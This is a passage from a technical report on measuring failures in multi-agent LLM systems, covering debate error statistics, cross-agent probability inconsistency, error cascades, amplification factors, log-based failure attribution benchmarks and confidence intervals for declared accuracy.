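A high kappa means that annotators apply the labels consistently, but it doesn't show that the labelled event caused the failure. For example, if the sales brief omits returns and the retrieval agent doesn't ask about them, every annotator might mark "not asking for clarification", even if the orchestrator would have ignored the question.

The groups also don't match the distinction between component and interaction failures. An agent that disobeys a clear task specification has failed as a component. Even the middle group includes a failure that can happen without another agent, which is acting against one's own reasoning. The share of traces with an "inter-agent" label therefore does not measure the compositional error rate.

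Automatic labels can be less stable than human ones. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, gave three additional LLM judges the same final answers and reference answers, and found that judges can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure. These judges didn't see the traces, which made the task harder. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that a developer can't use MAST to predict from a planned architecture which of the 14 failure modes to expect.

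### Errors in debates that succeed

A list of faults drawn only from failed runs doesn't show how often the same faults occur in successful ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* compares how often faults occur in failed and successful debates, in which several agents answer the same question. In most of its tasks, each agent first answers alone and states its confidence. In later rounds, it reads the other agents' answers, confidence and explanations, and can change its answer. The debate lasts at most five rounds and stops once the agents agree. If they still disagree after the last round, a moderator chooses the answer.

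The researchers ran 7,300 task instances from eight datasets, covering finance, medicine, ethics, programming and general knowledge, mostly with three, five or seven agents. The final answer was wrong in 3,543 of them, and 3,211 of these failures came after more than one round. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, summarised each of the 3,211 traces and attached three to eight tags with supporting evidence, which the researchers then grouped into six broad categories. Recovery failures, in which the agents miss or lose a chance to correct an error, appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. Consensus failures, such as agreeing before anyone has checked the answer, appeared in 83.4%.

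People then checked the labels on 200 failed debates, with three annotators per debate. They first described the errors without seeing the taxonomy, and 98.1% of these errors fitted one of its broad categories (93.4% fitted a detailed label). When they used the taxonomy, their sets of broad labels overlapped by 0.82 on average, where 1 means identical sets. The automatic labels scored 0.91 against the annotators' agreed labels for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones. This is good evidence that the labels describe failed debates as people would.

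For the comparison, the researchers took 500 successful multi-round debates from the six non-programming datasets. GPT-5.4-nano listed the errors in each debate without being told whether the final answer was right, and found at least one in 91.2% of them. The table gives the share of debates with each kind of error. The last two rows are more specific labels within the recovery and consensus categories.

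| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Use of tools or evidence | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Recovery | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Consensus | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Coordination | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Keeping a wrong framing after a correction | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Premature consensus | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Reasoning errors occur in 35% of failed debates and 35% of successful ones. An evaluator who looked only at failures would miss the second figure and might conclude that better reasoning would prevent a third of failures. If 500 debates fail and 500 succeed, which is close to the actual proportion for multi-round debates, 175 of each contain reasoning errors. A debate with a reasoning error therefore fails half the time, the same as any other debate. Agents keep a wrong framing in 300 of the failures and 40 of the successes, so 88% of debates with that error fail.

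The contrast is probably less sharp than the table suggests, because the instructions for tagging failed debates presupposed a failure and asked for at least three tags, while those for successes allowed an empty list. Communication errors, the sixth category, were tagged more often in successes (34.6% against 18.4%). The researchers attribute this mostly to minor problems that were tagged only under the instructions for successes, so they interpret only large gaps. The equal rates for reasoning errors could likewise hide a moderate difference. The human check also covered only failed debates, so nobody has measured how accurate the labels are on successes.

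The third and more fundamental reason is that the taxonomy defines a recovery failure as a group failing to find, repair or keep the better-supported answer. A group that fails in this way will usually end with a wrong answer, so part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.94 comes from the definition. Calling a failed debate a recovery failure often adds little information beyond the fact that someone had a chance to correct it.

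The study's own figures on how answers changed are more informative. They compare the majority's answer in the first round, before any discussion, with the final answer.

| First-round majority | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 35.0% | 3.6% |
| Wrong | 20.7% | 40.6% |

About 92% of the wrong final answers came from debates in which the majority was already wrong before discussion began (40.6% of all debates, out of the 44.2% that ended wrong). Most of these are component failures that discussion did not correct. Discussion turned a right majority into a wrong answer in only 3.6% of debates and did the opposite nearly six times as often, so its net effect was positive. The effect varied by subject. On medical questions, 56% of debates went from wrong to right, compared with 3% to 25% on the other five datasets. On ethics questions, more debates went from right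 to wrong (12.3%) than from wrong to right (3.3%).

A group can also lose a right answer during discussion if only a minority holds it. In 13.5% of debates, at least one agent in the minority started with the right answer, but the group finished with a wrong one. The rate was 11.4% with three agents and 17.7% with seven. In a larger group, more agents might start with the right answer, but there are also more agents who can outvote them.

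The researchers also ran the same questions through setups that differed in only one respect. Giving agents access to retrieved evidence lowered the failure rate on two question-answering datasets from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three to seven agents made no significant difference, and adding a supervisor reduced wavering between answers without reducing failures. Unlike the labels, these comparisons support causal conclusions, and they suggest that missing information did more harm in these debates than team structure did.

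All the debating agents were older open-weight models, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to gpt-oss with 120 billion. Current models may fail much less often or in other ways. The agents also debated a shared question, whereas delegation gives each agent a different job. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how an orchestrator and its receiving agents would fail. Evaluations of both debate and delegation still need to count errors in successful runs.

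### Consistent answers that conflict with each other

Some faults can't be found in any single agent's answer. Suppose one model gives a claim a probability of 0.84, and another, asked only about the claim's negation, gives the negation a probability of 0.89. Each number is possible by itself, but the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, and these add up to 1.73.

Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, measures such conflicts with a compositional residual, ε*. This is the distance from the combined answers to the nearest set of answers that obeys the rules of probability. For a claim with probability p and its negation with probability q,

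$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{|p+q-1|}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{0.73}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.516$$

The nearest consistent pair is 0.475 and 0.525, which takes 0.365 off each answer.

The residual also limits how much money the inconsistency could cost. Suppose the system treats its probabilities as fair prices. Someone sells it a contract for 84 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true, and another for 89 cents that pays $1 if the claim is false. Exactly one of them pays out, so the seller takes in $1.73, pays $1 and keeps 73 cents whatever happens. For m linked questions, Kotawala proves that

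$$\text{exposure} \leq \sqrt{m}\,\varepsilon^*$$

Exposure here is the size of the violation when each contract pays $1. With two questions, the limit is √2 × 0.516 = 0.73, which equals the seller's profit.

In a larger example, four specialist models each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest stock market listing by a US AI start-up in 2026. The sectors were infrastructure, model developers, applications and everything else, so the four probabilities should have added up to 1. No specialist knew about the other three questions. Their estimates added up to 2.50, and the residual was 0.749.

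Kotawala also proves that checking each component for consistency is enough to guarantee a consistent whole when no logical rule links one component's questions to another's. If any such rule exists, some combination of individually consistent answers will break it. The result assumes that the system takes each answer from the one component responsible for it. If every component answered every question consistently and the system averaged their answers, the average would also be consistent, but the system would need many more model calls.

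Whether the two conflicting probabilities count as an interaction failure depends on how the evaluator tests the components. A model can be well calibrated over many questions, so that about 84% of the claims it rates at 0.84 are true, and still be far off on one of them. If the evaluator tests only calibration, both models could pass and still contradict each other here, which would make the conflict an interaction failure. If the evaluator compares their answers with the true probability of this claim, at least one must be wrong by 0.365 or more, which is a component failure.

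In tests with four language models on 1,876 sets of linked questions, the residual was above zero in 33% to 94% of sets, depending on the logical relation between the questions. These shares include even tiny conflicts, some of which arise because each probability was estimated from a limited number of samples. The average limit on exposure was 0.137, far below the 0.73 in the example.

Software can repair a conflict by replacing the answers with the nearest consistent set. If the true probabilities obey the declared rules, this always lowers the total squared error by at least the square of the residual, which is the distance between the original and repaired answers. Suppose a claim's true probability is 0.9, but one model gives the claim 0.84 and another gives its negation 0.89. The repair changes these answers to 0.475 and 0.525, which lowers the total squared error from 0.628 to 0.361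 but makes the estimate for the claim much worse. The software can't determine which model is more reliable. It also needs someone to specify how the questions are related, which may not have been done when agents converse in free text.

### How far does one error travel?

An error in a conversation can make later errors more likely. In the debate study, agents ignored a tool's result in 11.6% of debates after a premature consensus, 2.8 times the rate at the same stage of comparable debates without one. Agents' confidence also rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points during failed debates, compared with 5.5 during successful ones. The researchers warn that the order of events doesn't establish a cause. A difficult question could lead agents both to agree too early and to ignore evidence.

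Planting an error gives better evidence because the experimenter knows where it started. Chen and colleagues did this in OrchestraBench and measured the cascade radius, the number of later stages that the error corrupts. They used chains of three to seven arithmetic steps, where each step needs the previous result. In each of 750 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, they planted one fault near the start. It was either a failing tool or one of four hidden or semantic faults: corrupted context, conflicting results, a premature action or an ambiguous instruction.

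| Steps in the chain | Mean radius, hidden and semantic faults | Share of the maximum | Mean radius, tool faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 93% | 0 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 93% | 0 |
| 5 | 2.80 | 93% | 0 |
| 6 | 3.63 | 91% | 0 |
| 7 | 4.67 | 93% | 0 |

The radius grows fivefold, mostly because longer chains have more steps to corrupt. The maximum possible radius is the chain's length minus two, and the errors reached 91% to 93% of that maximum at every length. Three of the four hidden and semantic faults always reached the maximum, since a calculation that starts from a wrong number gives a wrong result unless a later step replaces that number. Only the ambiguous instruction left the model a real chance to recover, and its radius rose from 0.7 to 3.7. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the growth is partly built into the task.

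When the tool failed, the model noticed and did the calculation itself, so the fault didn't spread, but when the context was corrupted, it had no sign that anything was wrong. This difference depends somewhat on the setting. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues presented the same calculation as a loan application passing through four roles, and the share of runs that recovered from a tool fault fell from 100% to 70%.

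Retrying did not repair the three faults that always spread, because the corrupted information was still there. When the model had permission to correct mistakes and was given the correct result of the previous step, it recovered from 67% of the hidden and semantic faults, compared with 8% when it had only the permission. A real orchestrator seldom has the correct intermediate result, so the 67% is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

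A single Claude model performed every step in these experiments, and the faults were changes to its prompts. The results therefore concern how one model handles bad input, not how separate agents mislead each other. The cascade radius also differs from an error rate, which counts a failed run once however far the error spread.

Chains are simpler than groups in which agents read each other's messages, where an error can return to the agent that started it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models such groups in the way that epidemiologists model infections:

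$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \big((1-\delta)I+\beta A\big)\,\mathbf{s}(t)$$

The vector s(t) gives the extent to which each agent holds the error in round t. β is the rate at which agents pick it up from messages, δ is the rate at which they drop it, and A records who reads whom (I is the identity matrix). While few agents hold the error, it spreads if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A in absolute value. If every agent reads the same number of others, ρ(A) is simply that number. Take five agents with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3. If each reads all four others, 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 exceeds 0.3 and the error spreads. If each reads only one, 0.1 is below 0.3 and it dies out. Developers can therefore limit spread by cutting connections or by making agents readier to abandon an unsupported claim.

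The researchers observed errors spreading fast through groups built around a central agent and more slowly through decentralized ones, and the model's curves closely followed these errors. But the researchers fitted the rates separately to each type of group, so the good fit is weaker evidence for the model than a correct prediction for a group not used in the fitting.

### Do error-amplification factors measure interaction?

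*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams of independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and teams with an orchestrator by a factor of 4.4. These figures do not measure exactly the harm that interaction does.

Researchers at Google and MIT compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents work alone and the system joins their outputs. Centralized teams have an orchestrator, decentralized teams debate, and hybrid teams have an orchestrator but also allow some direct messages between agents. The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture, with the same tools and matched computing budgets.

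Kim and colleagues define two different factors. The task-level factor divides the team's error rate by the single agent's:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1-P_{\text{team}}}{1-P_{\text{single}}}$$

P is the share of tasks completed successfully. The table applies the formula to some of their average success rates.

| Tasks and team | Single agent succeeds | Team succeeds | Task-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
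| Financial analysis, centralized | 34.9% | 63.1% | 0.57 |
| Planning in Minecraft, centralized | 56.8% | 28.2% | 1.66 |
| Planning in Minecraft, independent | 56.8% | 17.0% | 1.92 |
| Average of four of the six benchmarks, independent | 46.6% | 37.0% | 1.18 |

The overall values are modestly above one, between about 1.1 and 1.3. They fairly summarize whether a team does better or worse than one agent, but they don't isolate the effect of interaction. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A centralized team assigned the lookup, an inventory check and the crafting to three agents, although only the crafting was needed. The agents also shared one budget, so each had less for its own work. Unnecessary steps, smaller budgets and lost messages raise the factor, while useful division of labour lowers it.

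The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which Kim and colleagues estimate by analysing the tokens in the traces. They define this factor as the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the same figure as errors cascading to the final output, which is a different quantity. Hybrid teams scored 5.1 and decentralized teams 7.8. The highest value, 17.2, can't reflect one agent's mistake misleading another, because it belongs to the independent teams, whose agents never exchange messages.

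A ratio of error rates can rise without any interaction at all, as a theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows. It takes the failure rate that the independence baseline predicts for n agents with separate subtasks and divides it by one agent's failure rate p:

$$A = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p} \leq n$$

With four agents that each fail 5% of the time, the factor is 3.7. It comes entirely from the agents' own errors.

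*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the 17.2 and 4.4 alongside this theorem, but they can't be the kind of quantity it bounds. The teams had at most four agents, so the theorem would allow a factor of at most four. The 17.2 also doesn't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as single agents. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks across the four benchmarks averaged in the table, so a team that failed every time would fail only 1.87 times as often.

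The trace-level factor also did little to predict success. Its effect was close to zero (p = 0.66) in a regression that included other measures of coordination, and Kim and colleagues conclude that efficiency and overhead better explain the differences between architectures. Adding all the coordination measures, the single agent's success rate and the interaction terms raised the cross-validated share of variance explained only from 36.0% to 37.3%. To calculate a compositional error rate, an evaluator would need to know how often each agent succeeds at its own subtask when its inputs are correct, and neither factor uses that information.

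## Can the failing agent or step be identified from the logs?

Rerunning a system for experiments takes time and money, so operators often start by reading the traces of failed runs. Failure attribution from logs means identifying the agent that caused a failure, the step where it did so, or both. Researchers introduced the best-known benchmark in May 2025, and the best of their own methods found the right step in about one run in seven. By October 2026, a newer method found it in about half. Some of the remaining error comes from the labels, which list one culprit for every run even when there are several or none.

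### The earliest mistake that mattered

A failed run can contain many mistakes that did no harm. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, therefore look for a decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Let τ be the failed run, and let τ^(i,t) be the run that would have followed if agent i had acted correctly at step t. Earlier steps stay the same and later ones adapt to the correction. With Z = 1 for a failure and Z = 0 for a success, the mistake is decisive if

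$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$$

If C(τ) is the set of all decisive errors in the run, the label goes to the earliest:

$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)\in C(\tau)} t$$

Choosing the earliest step is a convention, and the double currency conversion shows how much this choice affects which step is blamed. The correct answer is $11 million, but the summary gives $12.1 million.

| Step | Agent | Action | A change that would have rescued the run |
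|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieval | Returns €10 million | None |
| 2 | Analysis | Converts the total to dollars and passes on "11 million" | Add the words "US dollars" |
| 3 | Writing | Takes the 11 million as euros and prints $12.1 million | Ask which currency it is |

Under the earliest-step rule, the analysis agent is at fault only because it acted first. Neither agent broke its instructions, and a brief that said which agent should convert the money would also have prevented the failure.

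*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule, which selects the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If an agent invents a fact and the verifier meant to catch such errors misses it, the rule labels the verifier as the failing agent. Taken literally, the rule selects the writing agent in the sales example, because that agent could still have asked about the currency at step 3. Two careful annotators following different published rules could therefore name different agents. The replay method *CausalFlow* avoids this choice because it can attribute the same failure to several steps.

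Sometimes no single correction is enough to make the run succeed, as when the brief omits returns and the retrieval agent also forgets a product. Zhang and colleagues let later steps change "to ensure correctness". On a generous reading, this would also repair the second fault, making the first one decisive. On a stricter reading, no agent counts as the cause of the failure.

### Who&When: the first results

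Zhang and colleagues applied their definition to 184 failed runs from 127 systems, a dataset they call Who&When. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs agents that do tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. Three experts spent a total of 84.3 hours labeling the runs, or nearly half an hour per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion.

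The researchers then had an LLM judge, GPT-4o, try to identify the failing agent and step in three ways. In the first, it read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it noticed. In the third, a binary search, it repeatedly chose the half of the log that it judged to contain the error, until one step was left. The table averages each method's results over the two kinds of system, and over tests in which the judge did and did not know the correct answer to the task.

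| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The two best figures, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, come from different methods. A judge that reads the whole log at once is better at identifying the agent but worse than chance at finding the step. Accuracy also depends heavily on the length of the log. The algorithm-generated systems needed at most ten steps, while Magentic-One's runs went up to 130, and all three methods scored close to zero on the longest of these.

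Part of the difficulty came from the prompt. When *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) numbered the steps in the log and reminded the judge of the annotators' guidelines, GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs rose from 6% to 24%.

In aggregate, even the three original methods all correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of Magentic-One's failures. That is enough for a team that only wants to know which agent to work on first.

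### Later results on the same runs

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest step accuracy so far on the pooled 184 runs. Its method first uses an LLM to map which earlier results or instructions each step used. It then marks suspicious steps, traces each error's origin and spread, and chooses the decisive one. In one run, a web agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant overlooked a film in it at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong count. The map links the three steps, and comparing the table with the assistant's list shows that the error began at step 16.

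*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) earlier took a similar approach with a method called CHIEF. CHIEF divides the log into subtasks and has an LLM write down what each should have produced. It then works backwards from the subtasks that fell short, ignoring errors that a later step corrected. The paper reports results for the two kinds of system separately, so the CHIEF figures below are averages weighted by the number of runs.

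| Method and model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once, GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Binary search, GLM-5.2 | 54.9% | 31.5% |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek-V3.2, correct answer unknown | 70% | 40% |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek-V3.2, correct answer known | 77% | 45% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

Most of DeFA's gain in step accuracy comes from the method, although a newer model also helps, since the same model finds only 17.9% of the failing steps in a single pass through the log. With each of three models, DeFA beat the best of seven other methods by 7.6 to 9.8 points. Those seven did not include CHIEF, which identifies the failing agent correctly more often than DeFA when given the correct answer to the task. Developers usually have that answer in testing, but operators usually don't have it in production.

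CHIEF used about 55,000 tokens per Magentic-One run, two and a half times as many as reading the log once. DeFA also needs several passes over each part of a long log. Replaying the task uses far more tokens. FAMAS, which repeats the failed task many times and compares the runs statistically, used about 432,000 tokens per run in Wang and colleagues' comparison. It found the right step in 41.4% of the Magentic-One runs, against CHIEF's 29.3%, but in only 23.8% of the shorter runs, against CHIEF's 52.0%. The extra tokens are therefore justified only for long traces.

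CHIEF and DeFA use an LLM to judge whether a correction would have made the run succeed, without rerunning the system to check. The annotators also judged this only by reading the logs. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with the annotators, and both the LLM and the annotators may have been wrong about what the correction would have done.

### What fuller traces add

The Who&When logs record each agent's output but not its input. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the runs. If the retrieval agent returns gross sales, for example, whether it is at fault depends on whether the text it received included "net of returns". Their benchmark, TraceElephant, records each agent's inputs, instructions and tools, as well as the system's code. It has 220 failed runs from three systems: Magentic-One, Captain-Agent (which assembles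 a new team for each task) and SWE-Agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as components.

An LLM agent running on GPT-4o received the traces, along with the correct answer or the test results. It could look up the inputs and outputs of individual steps.

| What the judge could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
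| Full trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Chen and colleagues describe the gains from full traces as 22% and 76%. These are relative increases, equal to about 12 and 13 percentage points. Recording the inputs is still probably the easiest improvement to make, because the software already has them when it calls the model.

Replay added only three points to step accuracy, and it didn't fully test the decisive-error definition. The judge proposed up to three suspect steps, intervened at each, and checked whether the next three steps improved. Chen and colleagues didn't wait for the final result because many runs would have failed later for other reasons.

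Agents that browse the web, edit code or otherwise interact with the outside world accounted for roughly half or more of the failures. Orchestrators and planners accounted for 18% to 29%, depending on the system, typically because they split the task badly or chose the wrong agent. These shares depend on the labelling rule. Always selecting the first mistake might assign more failures to orchestrators, since they act first, and fewer to checking agents.

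Early mistakes are the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, the judge found 8% of the decisive steps that came early in a run, 19% of those in the middle and 52% of the late ones. Yet this system's failures were concentrated in the early steps. A bad plan or brief may cause no visible trouble until much later. Operators should expect such a judge to miss many early mistakes.

### When the label itself is doubtful

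Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and considered 14 of the labels uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine of these, the system had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In five, responsibility was unclear between an orchestrator and the agent it instructed. In seven, they found no clear error at the labelled step. In one run, the orchestrator told the web agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked on an unrelated one without reporting the problem. Correcting either agent might have helped, but each run can be labelled with only one agent.

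Uncertain labels can reverse a comparison between judges. GPT-5 found the labelled step more often than GPT-4o on the 15 clear cases (53% against 44%), but less often on the 14 uncertain ones (7% against 24%). Both samples are small, and a model that disagrees with an uncertain label may be right.

How much experts disagree depends on what they have to decide. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to a failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2% and only one marked 56.1%. The paper concludes that judges' poor scores on earlier benchmarks came from the labels and not from the models, but this goes too far, because models still did poorly on long runs when they were scored on how well they ranked the steps that most experts had marked. On this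 measure, where 1 is a perfect score, the best model reached 0.79 on short runs but only 0.44 on Magentic-One's long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings.

Annotators agree much more when they look for one critical step. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators reached a kappa of 0.91 on customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120. Some of that agreement comes from the rule for choosing the step. If all annotators choose the earliest candidate, they will agree on the double conversion every time, but their agreement isn't evidence that the analysis agent was at fault.

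Newer benchmarks use deliberately inserted errors, so the cause of each failure is known without human labels. Who&When Pro, described in *ReCast* (2026), has 12,326 failed runs. Each was made by inserting one error into a successful run, and was kept only if the run then failed. DeFA identifies the correct step in 80.3% of a sample of these runs. Because each run has only one inserted error, a high score is no evidence of accuracy on runs with several.

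Planted errors can also be recognizable from the wording of a single step. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that read one step at a time, so it could not compare a step with anything before it. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of one text-game agent from Who&When Pro, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. On another benchmark, the same kind of classifier beat GPT-4.1 on planted errors (65.7% against 48.1%) but did much worse on natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%). Results on natural failures are therefore a better guide for operators choosing a method than results on planted ones.

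### How wrong labels distort the compositional error rate

Suppose 35 of the company's 100 runs fail, 23 through component failures and 12 through interaction failures. If the judge must attribute every failure to one agent, all 35 count as component failures. However accurate the judge is, the estimated compositional error rate is then 0% instead of 12%, and the company would spend money replacing agents that work.

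Allowing the judge to answer "interaction" removes this bias but introduces another. Suppose that, per 100 runs, the judge recognises half of the 12 interaction failures and mislabels a fifth of the 23 component failures as interaction failures. It then reports 6 + 4.6 = 10.6 interaction failures, which is close to the true 12, but almost half of the reported cases are wrong. If all 35 failures were component failures, the same judge would still report seven interaction failures.

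The correction for imperfect judges works here too. Let F be the number of failed runs, m the number the judge labels as interaction failures, a the share of true interaction failures it recognises, and b the share of component failures it mislabels. The true number is

$$I=\frac{m-bF}{a-b}=\frac{10.6-0.2\times 35}{0.5-0.2}=12$$

To estimate a and b, the engineers need failed runs whose cause they have established by other means, such as component tests and planned interventions. They can't estimate a from benchmarks like Who&When, because those benchmarks have no "interaction" label. A trace alone can't establish the cause either, because it doesn't show how the components perform on their own tests.

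### Two more permitted answers

Annotators and judges should have two further answers besides a single agent and step:

- **The handoff.** Changing what one agent sent or how the other read it would have rescued the run, and neither agent broke its instructions. The double conversion belongs here.
- **Several causes.** At least two agents made mistakes of their own. The annotator adds whether correcting any one of them would have been enough or whether all needed correcting.

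An omission from the brief still counts as the orchestrator's mistake if the orchestrator had the full specification. Without this restriction, annotators could easily choose "the handoff" for any difficult case. Requiring them to write down the two alternative changes would also discourage this.

*RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for decisions under rules, reports two figures that can be used when failures have several causes. The first is the percentage of failures each cause was involved in, and the second is each cause's share when every failure is split equally among its causes. Suppose that out of ten failures, the retrieval agent alone caused six, the writing agent alone caused two, and both contributed to the other two. The retrieval agent was involved in 80% of failures and the writing agent in 40%, which adds up to more than 100% because shared failures count once for each agent.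 With the equal split, their shares are 70% and 30%. Involvement is the better guide to what needs fixing, since the equal split is only a convention.

The scoring method also matters, because a judge can earn partial credit by naming every agent. On a benchmark that asks for all the faulty agents, Xu and Gao found that this strategy scored 49.2% with partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set counted, it scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. *POIROT* (2026) already uses exact-match scoring.

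The main objection to the new answers is that annotators will agree less. When TraceElephant's annotators could give only one answer, their Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure of agreement, like kappa) before discussion was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. With more options, one annotator may call the double conversion a handoff failure while another lists two causes, even though both understand it the same way. With lower agreement, evaluators also need more labelled runs for an equally precise estimate.

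That drawback is acceptable if the goal is to estimate the compositional error rate, which can't be done with labels that name a single culprit. It may not be acceptable to a team that only wants to know which agent to look at first. Annotators can serve both purposes by naming the earliest decisive step, if there is one, and then recording separately whether a change elsewhere would also have made the run succeed. The first answer stays comparable with existing benchmarks, and evaluators can publish annotator agreement for each answer.

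## Can these measures be declared as a system's accuracy?

A company can declare its system's success rate as accuracy if it specifies what counts as a success. It should report delegation fidelity and the compositional error rate alongside that figure, under their own names. Neither can replace the success rate, because agents can carry out delegated work faithfully and still produce a wrong result, and the compositional error rate is zero if all of a system's failures come from weak components, however often it fails.

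### Details that a declared figure needs

To interpret any of these figures, readers need to know which tasks it covers, which system version produced it, what its denominator is, how evaluators graded the results, and how large the sampling error might be.

The choice of tasks alone can change a system's measured accuracy. The customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* has 50 airline tasks, and an earlier review found errors in 24 of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* therefore used only the other 26, and the agents' accuracy was markedly higher on those than on the full set.

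The system's version includes the prompts, tools and surrounding software as well as the models. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, propose attaching a signed, machine-readable certificate to a score. The certificate would identify the model, software version, test data and method, and give a date by which the provider must measure again. In their worked example, the certificate expires after 90 days.

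When a system passes some requests to a person, its success rate depends on whether those requests are included in the denominator. Suppose the sales system passes on 40 of 400 requests and completes 234 of the rest correctly. Its success rate is 65% of the requests it handled alone but 58.5% of all requests. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, from the Coalition for Health AI, distinguishes transfers that policy requires, transfers made out of appropriate caution, and rescues after the agent has failed, of which only the rescues count as agent failures.

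The grading rule can matter just as much, as the gap between strict and lenient matching in DelegationBench showed. If an LLM judge did the grading, the declaration should also give the judge's measured error rates.

### An interval for the unexplained failures

The company's system fails in 35% of runs, and its three agents' separate failure rates add up to 23%, which leaves at least 12% unexplained. All four rates come from samples. If each rests on 400 independent runs, their variances add up, and the standard error of the 0.12 is

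$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35\times0.65+0.05\times0.95+0.10\times0.90+0.08\times0.92}{400}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.4386}{400}}\approx 0.033$$

The 95% interval is 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.033, or about 0.055 to 0.185. With 100 runs for each rate, the standard error doubles to 0.066 and the interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.25. That interval includes zero, so the company can't rule out that the agents' own errors explain the whole difference.

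The unexplained failures could exceed the upper end of the interval, because any overlap between the agents' failures would leave more failures unexplained. The interval also accounts only for random variation, so no number of extra runs would show whether an untested orchestrator is responsible for part of the 12 points.

Runs of the same task aren't independent, either. Suppose the 400 runs are 40 tasks repeated ten times each, and outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, so 400 runs provide about as much information as 108 independent ones. If this applies to all four rates, the interval widens to about −0.005 to 0.245. A company should test more tasks and repeat each one less often to get a precise average.

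Hard limits need a different calculation because violations are rare. If none of 400 independent runs breaks a limit, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/400, or one run in 133, at 95% confidence.

### When the scores share test data

Companies often test all their components on the same tasks. If the sample happens to contain too many easy tasks, every score comes out too high, so the errors in the scores are correlated. This correlation affects only the width of the interval, not the system's true success rate.

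Sokolov and colleagues calculated the effect for scores that combine accuracy, explainability and robustness. In place of agents, they used two models that predict credit risk for the same 300 people from a real German dataset. The models scored 0.913 and 0.906, and multiplying these gives 0.827 for a hypothetical chain of the two. The chain is hypothetical because neither model passes anything to the other.

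The correlation between the two scores' sampling errors is 0.712, and the 95% interval for the chain is 0.787 to 0.867. Treating the errors as independent gives 0.796 to 0.857, which is 23.6% too narrow. This calculation drew new random disturbances for the robustness test in each resample. When the researchers kept the disturbances fixed, the interval was 23.8% too narrow. If both scores contribute equally to the uncertainty, as they nearly do here, a correlation of ρ makes the independent interval too narrow by

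$$1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}=1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.712}}\approx 23.6\%$$

Suppose a buyer requires a score of at least 0.79. The chain passes under the narrow interval, which lies entirely above this threshold, but the result is undecided under the correct interval, which includes it.

In a separate simulation, Sokolov and colleagues had one program authorise an agent's actions and another verify them afterwards. Here the interval was 11.0% too narrow. Neither example shows how large the effect would be in a real team of language-model agents, but the calculation applies to any scores that share a test sample.

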